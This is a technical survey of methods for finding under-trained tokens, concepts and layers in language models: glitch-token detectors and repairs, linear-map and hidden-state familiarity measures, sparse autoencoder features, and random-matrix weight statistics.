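A model receives a token as a number, without its letters. A token can appear millions of times in training without the model learning how many letters it has, unless the string also appears spelled out or split into smaller tokens. A model that miscounts the letters lacks this one fact, but the token may still have been common in training.

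Tang and colleagues checked how much their counts depend on the length task. Without it, the number of glitch tokens falls by 15% to 29%, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B still has 16,579 (12.9%) and Qwen3.8-27B has 23,706 (9.5%), so letter counting explains only a small part of the gap between these figures and the strict ones. They also argue that failures on the length task are mostly specific to the token, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it. But tokens vary in length and script, and a model that counts badly would still get the short, simple ones right.

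Comparing large and small models with the same tokenizer is more informative. The table separates the failures using the totals Tang and colleagues report.

| Failures | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | 23,464 | 21,740 |
| Spelling but not repetition | 4,846 | 3,439 | 11,688 | 7,820 |
| Length only | 5,447 | 2,390 | 13,135 | 6,485 |

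In each pair, the larger model has less than half as many length-only failures, but only 7% to 14% fewer repetition failures. General ability probably explains the drop in length-only failures, since exposure cannot if the two models in a pair learned from similar text. Repetition failures hardly depend on size, as we would expect if the tokenizer and the training data caused them, although a badly worded prompt could also make both models fail.

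### Fragments that rarely stand alone

Some failures involve word fragments that the model may handle well inside longer words. Fan and colleagues give two examples from the 685-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3-0324. When asked to repeat "Azalera", it wrote "saysay", and when asked to spell "ispiele", it wrote "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". "ispiele" looks like the end of "Beispiele", the German word for "examples". If so, the model had learned roughly what the token means but not its letters.

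If a tokenizer splits "Beispiele" into "Be" and "ispiele", the token "ispiele" would appear often, but almost never at the start of a quotation, where a repetition test puts it. A model could fail to repeat such a token even if its vector is well trained.

The token "rastructure" in Qwen3.8-27B is a fragment left over from building longer tokens such as "Infrastructure". The model handles "Infrastructure" correctly but fails on "rastructure", which probably rarely appears as a separate token and may well be under-trained.

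### GlitchProber: classifying activations

An embedding is only the start of the computation, so a detector can also look at what the later layers do with it. GlitchProber works as follows:

1. It asks the model to repeat a random 10% of the vocabulary and labels each token by whether the model succeeds.
2. For each of these prompts, it records values from selected layers (19 to 28 of the 32 in Llama 2). These are the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and two sets of values inside the feed-forward layers.
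3. It compresses the values to 75 numbers with principal component analysis and trains a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary between the two groups.
4. It classifies the remaining tokens and gives the repetition test to every token that the classifier flags.

The last step makes precision 100% by design. Average recall over five models was 64.47%, compared with 26.52% for GlitchHunter's clusters. GlitchHunter's own paper reported 63% recall on other models, with spelling and length tasks included, so the difference between the two methods may be smaller under other definitions.

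Without the final repetition test, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from about 0.86 to 0.52, which implies that only around 40% of the flagged tokens were glitch tokens. The paper also gives a lower average F1 score for the full method, 0.78, which matches its recall figures where 0.86 does not. Activations therefore narrow the search well but do not identify glitch tokens reliably.

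The differences between glitch and normal tokens were greatest in the later layers. *GlitchProber* interprets this as a small initial disturbance that grows through the model. But activations often become larger in later layers anyway, which would increase a distance measured in absolute units. The later layers also prepare the answer, so a classifier that uses them may be detecting that the model is about to make a mistake, whatever the cause. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how much training the token had.

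### GlitchMiner: searching for uncertainty

Wu and colleagues' GlitchMiner assumes that a model is unsure what to write when it meets a glitch token. It measures this by entropy. If p(v|t) is the probability that the model's answer begins with token v when asked to repeat token t, the entropy is

H(t) = −Σ p(v|t) log p(v|t), summed over the vocabulary

It is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and log 100, or about 4.6, if it is equally divided between 100 tokens. Measuring it for the whole vocabulary would require a prompt for every token, so GlitchMiner estimates it from the gradient. Starting from a token c with embedding e_c, it looks at the 32 nearest untested tokens and estimates

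H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (e_t − e_c)

It tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates and moves to the one whose measured entropy is highest. Then it repeats the process.

The estimate is accurate only near c, and the search found far fewer glitch tokens when Wu and colleagues extended it to the whole vocabulary. They started each search at the shortest vector, but random starting points worked about as well.

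The table compares GlitchMiner with Land and Bartolo's ranking on six of the ten models. Each entry is the number of glitch tokens among 1,000 picks.

| Model | Ranking, first 1,000 | GlitchMiner, first 1,000 | Ranking, second 1,000 | GlitchMiner, second 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 664 | 568 | 271 | 596 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 319 | 86 | 213 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 893 | 839 |
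| Gemma-2-9B | 623 | 775 | 360 | 314 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 393 | 396 | 103 | 120 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 110 | 219 | 20 | 83 |

Across all ten models, GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens in 2,000 picks, and the ranking found 886. GlitchMiner's advantage is modest on average but large in Llama 2 and Mistral, where most of the glitch tokens it found were probably not among the most extreme vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking did better until the obvious candidates ran out. Wu and colleagues describe the ranking as a search for small norms. If they also used norms for the Gemma models, which have tied embeddings, the comparison there is unfair, because Land and Bartolo recommend using the distance from unused tokens for such models.

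The way each method works suggests which glitch tokens it would miss, though the counts do not show how far the lists overlap. A search for short vectors misses glitch tokens that are well-trained fragments, as "ispiele" may be, and those with long input embeddings, such as the gambling phrases in gpt-oss. Clustering misses glitch tokens surrounded by normal ones. GlitchMiner is likely to miss tokens that produce a confident wrong answer, because their entropy is low. GlitchProber can miss kinds of glitch token that are scarce in its 10% sample.

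### Spelling the same text with other tokens

Odd vectors and bad behaviour can occur in the same tokens without one causing the other. A repair experiment can provide stronger evidence of causation because it changes the token while keeping the text the same.

Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rule that creates each glitch token, so that the tokenizer would leave the string in smaller pieces. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B. But it also made 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens fail, and raised the overall glitch rate in both models. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" stops the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", which then reaches the model as three tokens that it cannot handle properly.

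Their solution, GlitchPatch, leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces only the glitch token's number in the model's input. It looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same bytes, including sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. A quick score based on the failure rates of the individual tokens and neighbouring pairs selects up to eight candidates. Each candidate must then pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test, and GlitchPatch rates the survivors on 12 further prompts:

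U = N_fix/12 − 2 N_reg/m₊ − 0.02 Δ/8

N_fix is the number of prompts that the original token fails and the new spelling passes, and N_reg is the reverse. m₊ is the number of prompts that the original token passes, and Δ is the number of tokens the new spelling adds. Suppose a glitch token passes 4 of the 12 prompts. A spelling that adds two tokens and passes all 12 scores 0.66. If it fixed the same eight prompts but broke one of the original four, it would score 0.16. GlitchPatch takes the highest-scoring spelling, provided it scores above 0.05, and checks it on four more prompts before using it.

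Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens, from 80.50% in Gemma-4-E4B to 91.04% in Llama-3.1-70B. It never replaces normal tokens, so none of them got worse. The final tests used different wording from the prompts that guided the search.

The repair changes neither the weights nor the text, so if the model then answers correctly, it can handle the string, and the fault lay in how it processed that particular token. Some of the gains may have another explanation, because smaller tokens make any string easier to spell or count, even one whose usual token is well trained. This objection applies less to repetition, and the average fix rate among tokens that failed the repetition task was still 82.24%.

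A test that involves no spelling gives better evidence. For each model, Tang and colleagues took 1,000 passages that each contained a glitch token and measured how well the model predicted the 32 tokens after it. Replacing the glitch token with familiar tokens, while keeping those 32 tokens the same, lowered the prediction loss by 3.8% on average, and by 4.4% where GlitchPatch had found a working replacement. The effect is small, but it shows that the model got more usable information about the passage from the familiar tokens than from the glitch token.

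The choice of replacement spelling also affects the result. Replacing each glitch token with the two pieces from its last merge fixed only 38% to 44% of the tokens in three models, and replacing it with single characters or bytes fixed 48% to 54% at best. A model that fails on one alternative spelling may succeed on another, so a single failed replacement does not show that the string is unfamiliar.

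### Editing the vector or the later layers

GlitchPatch bypasses the token's input embedding and everything that later layers have learned to do with it. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchEdit, a narrower method that changes only the embedding and requires no further training. It mixes the glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, in varying proportions, and keeps the original embedding if no mixture works.

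In the ten-model comparison, GlitchEdit fixed 58.39% of the glitch tokens by changing only their vectors. This is the most direct evidence that an embedding's position can cause a fault. In tied models, though, the edit also changes the output embedding.

It is less obvious why mixing in neighbours should help a model repeat an exact string, since the neighbours are different strings. The original vector may have identified the token but been outside the range that the later layers could use, in which case the neighbours moved it back into that range. An untrained token is unlikely to have a vector like that, because its starting value was random.

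Fan and colleagues' GlitchCleaner corrects the later layers without changing the embeddings. It adds small trainable matrices, amounting to less than 0.1% of the model's parameters, to the feed-forward parts of layers such as 19 to 28 in Llama 2. A switch activates them only when the input contains a known glitch token. After training on glitch tokens paired with the right answers, five models repeated 86.88% of their glitch tokens correctly. Tang and colleagues measured 70.73% with their own tests and models.

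Fan and colleagues appear to have trained and tested on the same tokens, so the added matrices may have memorised the answers. A successful repair in the later layers also does not show that the fault began there. However, the later layers have to tell the tokens apart for the repair to work, and they could hardly do that if weight decay had shrunk thousands of the vectors to almost nothing. Most of these glitch tokens must therefore still have had distinct vectors, either from training or from their random starting values.

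GlitchProber also tries to repair glitch tokens. It finds feed-forward units that are active for more than 99% of normal tokens, or for none of them, and pushes a glitch token's activations towards that pattern. This fixed 50.06% of glitch tokens in the GlitchProber paper and 24.63% in the ten-model comparison, so many glitch tokens evidently need more than a general correction towards normal activity.

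### The cases that remain

GlitchPatch failed to repair 12.5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. The largest group with a single clear cause is the 5% that have no alternative spelling, mostly single bytes and very short units. For these tokens, the experiment cannot show whether the problem is a bad vector or an unfamiliar string.

For another 5.6%, alternatives existed but none improved the results enough. The model may not have learned these strings in any form, as with words from languages that were scarce in its training data, or it may lack the general ability to spell and count them. A lack of general ability probably explains some cases, since the fix rate was higher in the larger Llama and Gemma models than in the smaller ones. A looser cutoff, which accepted any spelling with a positive score, raised the fix rate in Qwen3.8-27B from 87.50% to 90.23% but made behaviour less stable.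 A further 1.7% received a replacement that failed the final tests.

Only about 30 of the 29,451 glitch tokens (0.1%) failed all 12 prompts in their original form. GlitchPatch does not modify these because its formula divides by the number of prompts passed, which is zero for them. Some prompts are easy to pass by luck, such as one asking whether a string's length falls within a given range. Even so, almost none of the glitch tokens were completely unreadable to the model, and it may have partly learned many of them.

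### Glitch tokens in current models

Recent open-weight models still have many glitch tokens by the broad definition. Tang and colleagues found that 6.8% of the vocabulary failed the repetition task in Qwen3.8-27B, 7.9% in GLM-4.7-Flash and 8.3% in Gemma-4-31B. Fan and colleagues report that repetition failures fell from 2,539 in version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct to 1,020 in version 0.3. They attribute the decline to broader training data, because they regard glitch tokens as essentially untrained. The later version may also be better at following the instruction to repeat.

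The evidence for closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues cite reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The GPT-5 report, the analysis of gambling phrases in OpenAI's shared tokenizer, does concern single tokens. The GPT-6 report is a user's complaint about an endless repetition loop, which can have other causes.

The strange text reported from Claude Opus 5 does not point to under-trained tokens, because the prompts that triggered it consisted of common words and punctuation, which have had plenty of training. The forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports that the words "see the below" followed by a dash made the model write strange text and then attribute it to the user. The post explains that the model treated the message as unfinished and continued it. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes a similar effect from a few spaced dashes, which the blogger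 tested 649 times. One reply was about a cartographer and ran to about 5,000 tokens.

Glitch tokens in open models seldom affect standard English tests. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, 1.9% of the questions in four benchmarks contained one. GlitchPatch made a replacement in 489 cases, and in seven of them this changed whether the answer was correct. Glitch tokens were much more common in the text that Li and colleagues examined. Their rarity in Tang and colleagues' newer results is consistent with a lack of training, but it would also arise if many of them were words from other languages, which English benchmarks rarely contain.

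## Can geometry show that a concept or fact was barely learned?

Every token has its own row in the embedding matrix, which researchers can measure even if the token never appears in training. Concepts and facts have no such row. If a particular village never appears in the training data, the model may still have well-trained embeddings for every token in its name, and it processes the name with the same layers as any other text.

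Researchers therefore have to estimate where a concept is in the hidden states. One simple method averages the hidden states from texts that involve the concept, does the same for texts that don't, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is always a vector, even if the model doesn't represent the concept. Suppose hidden states have d entries that vary independently with standard deviation σ, and each average covers n texts. If the two groups don't really differ, the vector still has a length of about

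σ√(2d/n)

With σ = 1 and d = 4,096, this is about 9 for 100 texts and 0.9 for 10,000. The length of a concept vector therefore depends partly on sample size, and a concept absent from training has no equivalent of an absent token's near-zero row. Researchers have had more success measuring how simply a model gets from a subject to a fact about it, and how its hidden states differ between familiar and unfamiliar names.

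### Linear maps and training counts

The best evidence based on real training counts comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis", "plays" and "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state for the subject at a middle layer, and o the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. Many nonlinear steps lie between the two, but for some relations a single linear map gives nearly the same result:

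o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W measures how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples of the relation. To score the map, the researchers used it to edit hidden states. For example, they edited the state for "Miles Davis" so that the model should predict "guitar", and checked whether it did. They call the share of successful edits causality.

They fitted these maps for 24 factual relations in GPT-J and in the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models. For OLMo, they searched about 2 trillion tokens of training data for sequences that contained both the subject and the object of a fact. A relation's causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of these co-occurrences, and more weakly with the counts of subjects or objects alone. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the average passed about 1,000 co-occurrences in the larger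 OLMo, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo. In the OLMo models, this held at both early and late checkpoints, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than the stage of training.

A low score does not show that the model failed to learn a relation. Stars and their constellations co-occur only about 21 times on average, and causality for this relation was 44% in the larger OLMo. Yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples. The score also describes a whole relation, so it cannot single out one rare fact among many common ones. The link with frequency is a correlation, since Merullo and colleagues did not retrain the models with altered counts, because of the cost.

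### Predicting counts in another model

Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict the counts from the geometry. They trained a regression on one model and tested it on the other, using relations the regression had not seen. The table shows how often its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. It also shows results for a regression that used only the model's accuracy and the probability of the right answer, and for guessing the average count.

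| Count to predict | Tested on | Linear-map scores | Answer probabilities | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and object together | OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The linear-map scores clearly helped predict object counts in GPT-J. For subject–object pairs in OLMo, they were hardly better than guessing the average, even though pair counts had the strongest correlation with causality. That correlation uses averages for whole relations, whereas the regression estimates counts for individual pairs, most of which are close to the average.

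Individual estimates could be far off. The true count for "Princess Diana" in GPT-J's training data is 27,094, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. With errors of this size, the method can roughly estimate how common an object was, but it could not distinguish a fact that appeared ten times from one that appeared five hundred times.

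### Short hidden states for unfamiliar images

In studies of image classifiers, hidden vectors were often shorter for images unlike those in the training data, which suggested that hidden states could reveal unfamiliar inputs. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Suppose we replace each weight between a hidden unit and a class with +1 or −1, according to its sign. The score of a class is then the total activation of the units that favour it, minus the total for those that oppose it. Training tends to make the network activate only units that favour the correct class, so the score of that class approaches the sum of all the activations. This sum is the L1 norm, a measure of the vector's length, so a short vector corresponds to low confidence.

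In their experiments, this effect depended on how the training images were labeled. When every image had the same label, length did not separate familiar from unfamiliar images. When the labels were random, length separated the training images from unfamiliar ones, but it did not separate new images of the same kinds from unfamiliar ones. Length therefore reflects how well the network has learned to tell inputs apart, and exposure alone does not produce the effect. Language models have to tell contexts apart to predict the next token, so a similar effect is plausible in them.

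Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the vectors of unfamiliar images concentrate around a single centre, and used distance from that centre to detect such images. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes a similar effect in networks' outputs, which often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input.

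However, these patterns depend on the network. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examined a detector that compares an image's vector with the training classes' vectors. Halving the length of the unfamiliar images' vectors made the detector accept all of them as familiar. The paper also reports vector lengths that violate the assumption behind Park and colleagues' method, and suggests that such methods may need special training.

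### Unfamiliar names in language models

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for these effects in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They asked each model to complete 12,293 factual sentences. To sort the wrong answers into two groups, they blocked the attention from the subject to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Some wrong answers depended strongly on the subject, such as naming Chicago as the birthplace of Barack Obama, who lived and worked there. Others hardly depended on it, such as guessing "Portland" for the birthplace of an obscure person.

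In Llama 3's middle layers, the hidden states of subjects that led to detached guesses were on average about 5% shorter than those of subjects that led to correct answers. When the error depended on the subject, the hidden states were almost as long as those for correct answers. The 5% gap is far smaller than the gaps among token embeddings. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the padding rows are a quarter as long as ordinary embeddings. A single short hidden state is therefore weak evidence that a subject was rare in training.

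Detached guesses and correct answers differed more in the hidden states at the end of the sentence. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity among these states was about 0.5 for detached guesses and 0.2 for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues explain that little information about an unfamiliar subject reaches this position, so the hidden states mostly contain what the prompts have in common. The vectors are close together because they lack specific content, much as Huang and colleagues found for images.

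Researchers often measure such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Llama's final hidden states separated detached guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.69 for errors that depended on the subject. The lower score is a serious weakness in a detector of false answers, but it matters less in a search for gaps in training, because a model that associates Obama with Chicago has learned something about both.

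Cheang and colleagues did not have counts of how often each subject appeared in the training data, so they used Wikipedia page views as a substitute. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94% of answers were detached guesses, compared with 34% among the most-viewed. Page views alone detected these guesses with an AUROC of 0.87, nearly as well as the hidden states did. The geometry seems to follow exposure, but it adds little to what page views already show.

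### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

A model can recognise a name and still contain very little information about the person or place. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The prompts were about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names, and 42 invented names.

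Instead of length, Brzezinka measured how activity was spread over the units of a feed-forward layer, before the model had written any of its answer. One measure was the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σ aᵢ⁴ / (Σ aᵢ²)², where aᵢ is the activation of unit i

The measure is 1 if a single unit is active and 1/n if n units are equally active. Doubling every activation leaves it unchanged, so it does not depend on the length of the vector.

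The better of this measure and a related entropy-based one separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every category and model. It separated famous names from real but obscure ones almost as well, so the invented names' odd spelling cannot explain the result. Brzezinka chose the best layer for each test, which can produce an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.74 by chance, but the results were well above that.

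Even the smallest model passed this test, yet it got all five answers fully correct for none of the 42 famous athletes. The largest model did so for 19. Under more lenient marking, the figures were 6 and 33. The spread of activations also did little to predict which answers about famous athletes would be correct. This spread can show that a model recognises a name, but the model may still have barely learned the facts about that person.

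### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers can also look for directions that carry information about familiarity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on a finished model's hidden states. It rewrites each hidden state x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ), x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dictionary entry is called a feature. Its encoder vector wᵢ and offset bᵢ determine its activation fᵢ, and its decoder vector dᵢ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises using many features at once. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept.

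Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders to compare known and unknown players, films, cities and songs in two Gemma 2 models. They counted an entity as known if the model recalled at least two facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active in the two groups.

Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. In the smaller model, a feature for known entities responded to "Michael Jordan", and one for unknown entities responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best features worked for all four kinds of entity and were in the middle layers. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown entities were active more often on these titles, and those for known entities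 less often.

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether a feature affected behaviour by adding its decoder vector to the hidden states. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the smaller chat model refuse almost every question, even about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent facts about a player who does not exist. The unknown-entity direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name, making it harder for them to retrieve facts.

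In these models, unfamiliarity therefore appears as an extra active direction, whereas the input embedding of a token absent from training often stands out because its norm is small. The model must have learned this direction from many examples, so the direction is itself well trained, even though it signals missing knowledge. Because Ferrando and colleagues defined "known" by what the model could recall, the direction indicates what the model can retrieve about a name, not how often the name appeared in training.

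### Dead features

Many autoencoders contain dead features, which never become active on any test input. These features show that the autoencoder was under-trained, but the language model may have no corresponding gap, because a feature's encoder and decoder vectors belong to the autoencoder. Dead features resemble absent tokens in that neither vector receives a gradient. The decoder vector's gradient is proportional to the feature's activation, which is zero.

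The share of dead features depends heavily on the autoencoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the same layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of features were dead in the autoencoder with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The language model was the same each time, so gaps in its knowledge cannot explain the increase.

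Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many deaths to a shared offset in the hidden states. With the same settings, they found almost no dead features for GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. If μ is the average hidden state, the input to a feature has a constant part and a part that varies:

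w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

A large negative constant keeps the feature off for every input. Simon and colleagues describe the size of the offset by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. The share of features that start out permanently negative is approximately

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 test inputs. The formula gives about 1 in 100,000 for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15, which is roughly the value in AlphaFold3. Autoencoders that keep only the strongest few features on each input lose many more, because the same features keep winning.

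Subtracting μ from AlphaFold3's hidden states cut the share of features that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. The subtraction does not change the model, so these dead features were not evidence of what it had learned. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found dead features even on artificial data, with no language model involved, and suggests that training had settled on poor solutions.

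### Rare, missing and short features

Rarely active features are hard to interpret too. The early replication *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found no dead features, but more than half were active on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens. Some rare features may correspond to rare but well-learned concepts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many very frequently active features have real functions, such as tracking a token's position or part of speech.

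A model may know a concept even if a sparse autoencoder has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting values. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine autoencoders that differed only in these values, and each had features that the others lacked.

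Rarer concepts are less likely to have their own feature. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was a little below 1/N, where N is the number of features that were not dead (about 12 million in the largest autoencoder). Larger dictionaries therefore include rarer concepts. But the autoencoders learned from text similar to Claude's own training data, so a concept that was rare for the model was also rare for the autoencoder. A missing feature could mean that the model barely learned the concept, or only that the autoencoder rarely saw it. Training an autoencoder on text in which every concept is equally common would help separate these explanations.

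The length of a decoder vector is even less informative. In Templeton and colleagues' design, the penalty on each feature is proportional to fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, the feature's activation times the length of its decoder vector. Halving dᵢ and doubling fᵢ changes neither the penalty nor the reconstruction, so the loss does not determine the length of dᵢ. A feature with a short decoder vector may still have high activations and an important role.

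### Autoencoders on untrained models

If autoencoder features showed what a model had learned, they should look much worse in a model that had learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. Another language model then described each feature and used the description to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature.

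In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random weights. When the researchers replaced the input embeddings with fresh noise at every token, the scores fell almost to chance. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, which is enough for an autoencoder to find features that respond to particular words. An easily described feature is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the concept.

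Features in random and trained models did differ in how many kinds of token activated them. Most features in random models responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as features for abstract concepts should. This measure could help show whether a model learned a concept beyond the words that name it, but Heap and colleagues did not compare the measure with how often concepts appeared in training.

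### Tests still to be done

A limited search found no study that measures hubness among concept directions or autoencoder features and compares it with training counts. The closest work, *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, covers only tokens and contexts. Hubness among features would also depend on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that a single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest autoencoder corresponded to eleven narrower ones in the largest. If those eleven are each other's nearest neighbours, they fill each other's nearest-neighbour lists at k = 10 and leave no place for a more central feature, even though the language model is the same.

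Merullo and colleagues measured linear maps and had exact training counts, whereas Cheang and colleagues measured norms and similarities with only page views to indicate frequency. Researchers could count how often names appear in OLMo's training data and measure the norm, centrality and k-occurrence of the names' hidden states. To test whether frequency affects this geometry, they could adapt the pseudoword experiments on word embeddings. Before training a small model, they could replace a real person's name in the training data with several invented names, each appearing at a different frequency.

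## Can weight statistics show that a head, layer or circuit was barely trained?

The parts of a model that process facts and concepts have their own weights, although the facts and concepts themselves do not. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which adds its results to the hidden state at every position. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head compares the current position with each earlier one, turns the comparisons into attention weights that sum to 1, and uses them to average the value vectors it has computed for those positions. The layer's feed-forward part then processes each position separately with thousands of units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, passes it through an activation function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the hidden state. A circuit is a group of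 heads and neurons, often in several layers, that together perform one task, such as copying a name from earlier in the text.

### Idle, redundant or under-trained

In most models, no head or layer is comparable to a token that never appears in training. Every text passes through all the layers, so nearly all their weights receive a gradient at every step. A head in such a model can therefore be under-trained only in the sense that more training, or different text, would still improve it. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because each token passes through only a few of a layer's parallel feed-forward blocks. Developers can count how many tokens each block receives.

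A head may contribute little because it is under-trained, because it has nothing to do on the text researchers test, or because another head does the same work and the model needs only one of them. Removing the head barely changes the loss in any of these cases. Checkpoints and retraining are more informative, since checkpoints show whether the head once contributed more and retraining shows whether it can learn to contribute more.

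### Comparing a weight matrix with a random one

Weight matrices start out random, so researchers can look for missing training by checking whether a matrix still looks random. Take a matrix with n rows and m columns (m ≤ n) and independent entries of standard deviation σ. If the matrix is large, its singular values ν follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution:

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π σ² m ν), for ν between ν₋ and ν₊

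ν₋ = σ(√n − √m), ν₊ = σ(√n + √m)

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with σ = 0.02, nearly all singular values are between 0 and 2.56. Larger values suggest that training has added structure.

*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) applied this test to image classifiers. In a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, most singular values still followed a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur curve after training. Only a few were larger than random weights would produce, and only their singular vectors clearly differed from random ones. Much larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, gave similar results. A mostly random spectrum is therefore normal in a well-trained layer, and only the values above the random range are informative.

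A layer can also learn without producing any such values. Thamm and colleagues trained one network in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. Its second layer had an almost unchanged Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, yet the network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% for normal training and 10% for guessing among the ten classes. Resetting that layer to its starting weights lowered accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something.

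Random matrix theory explains how this can happen. If training adds a change of strength s along a single pair of directions, a new singular value rises above the random range only if s exceeds σ(nm)^¼. For a square matrix, this threshold is half of ν₊, or 1.28 in the example above. Weaker changes stay hidden among the random values, even if there are many of them.

Subtracting the starting weights removes most of this noise. When Thamm and colleagues analysed the difference between the final and initial weights of the lazy network, they found a few learned directions on top of a random background. This tests for training much better than the final matrix alone, but it requires the starting weights, which few developers publish. Thamm and colleagues also note that a network that perfectly learned to imitate another network with random weights could end up with weights that look random, and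 no comparison with randomness could then detect the training.

### The power-law exponent

Martin and Mahoney concentrate on the largest singular values. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they proposed that training gives weight matrices a heavy tail, with more very large values than a random matrix has. If λ stands for the squared singular values, the tail follows a power law:

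ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), for λ above some cutoff λ_min

The usual estimate of the exponent from the N values above the cutoff is

α = 1 + N / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

Doubling λ makes values 8 times rarer when α = 3 and 64 times rarer when α = 6. Supporters of the theory regard layers with α between 2 and 6 as well trained, those with a higher α as under-trained, and those with a lower α as overfitted. Other researchers have used α to decide which layers to prune and which should learn faster.

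The evidence that such statistics predict quality comes mainly from whole models. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) sums α log λ_max over all layers, where λ_max is a layer's largest squared singular value, and reports that the sum correlates very well with test accuracy across many series of pretrained networks. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) says that a later study, *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020), also found several spectral measures strongly predictive for vision models, as long as the models compared were from the same group. These correlations do not show that a layer with a high α is the weak one in its model.

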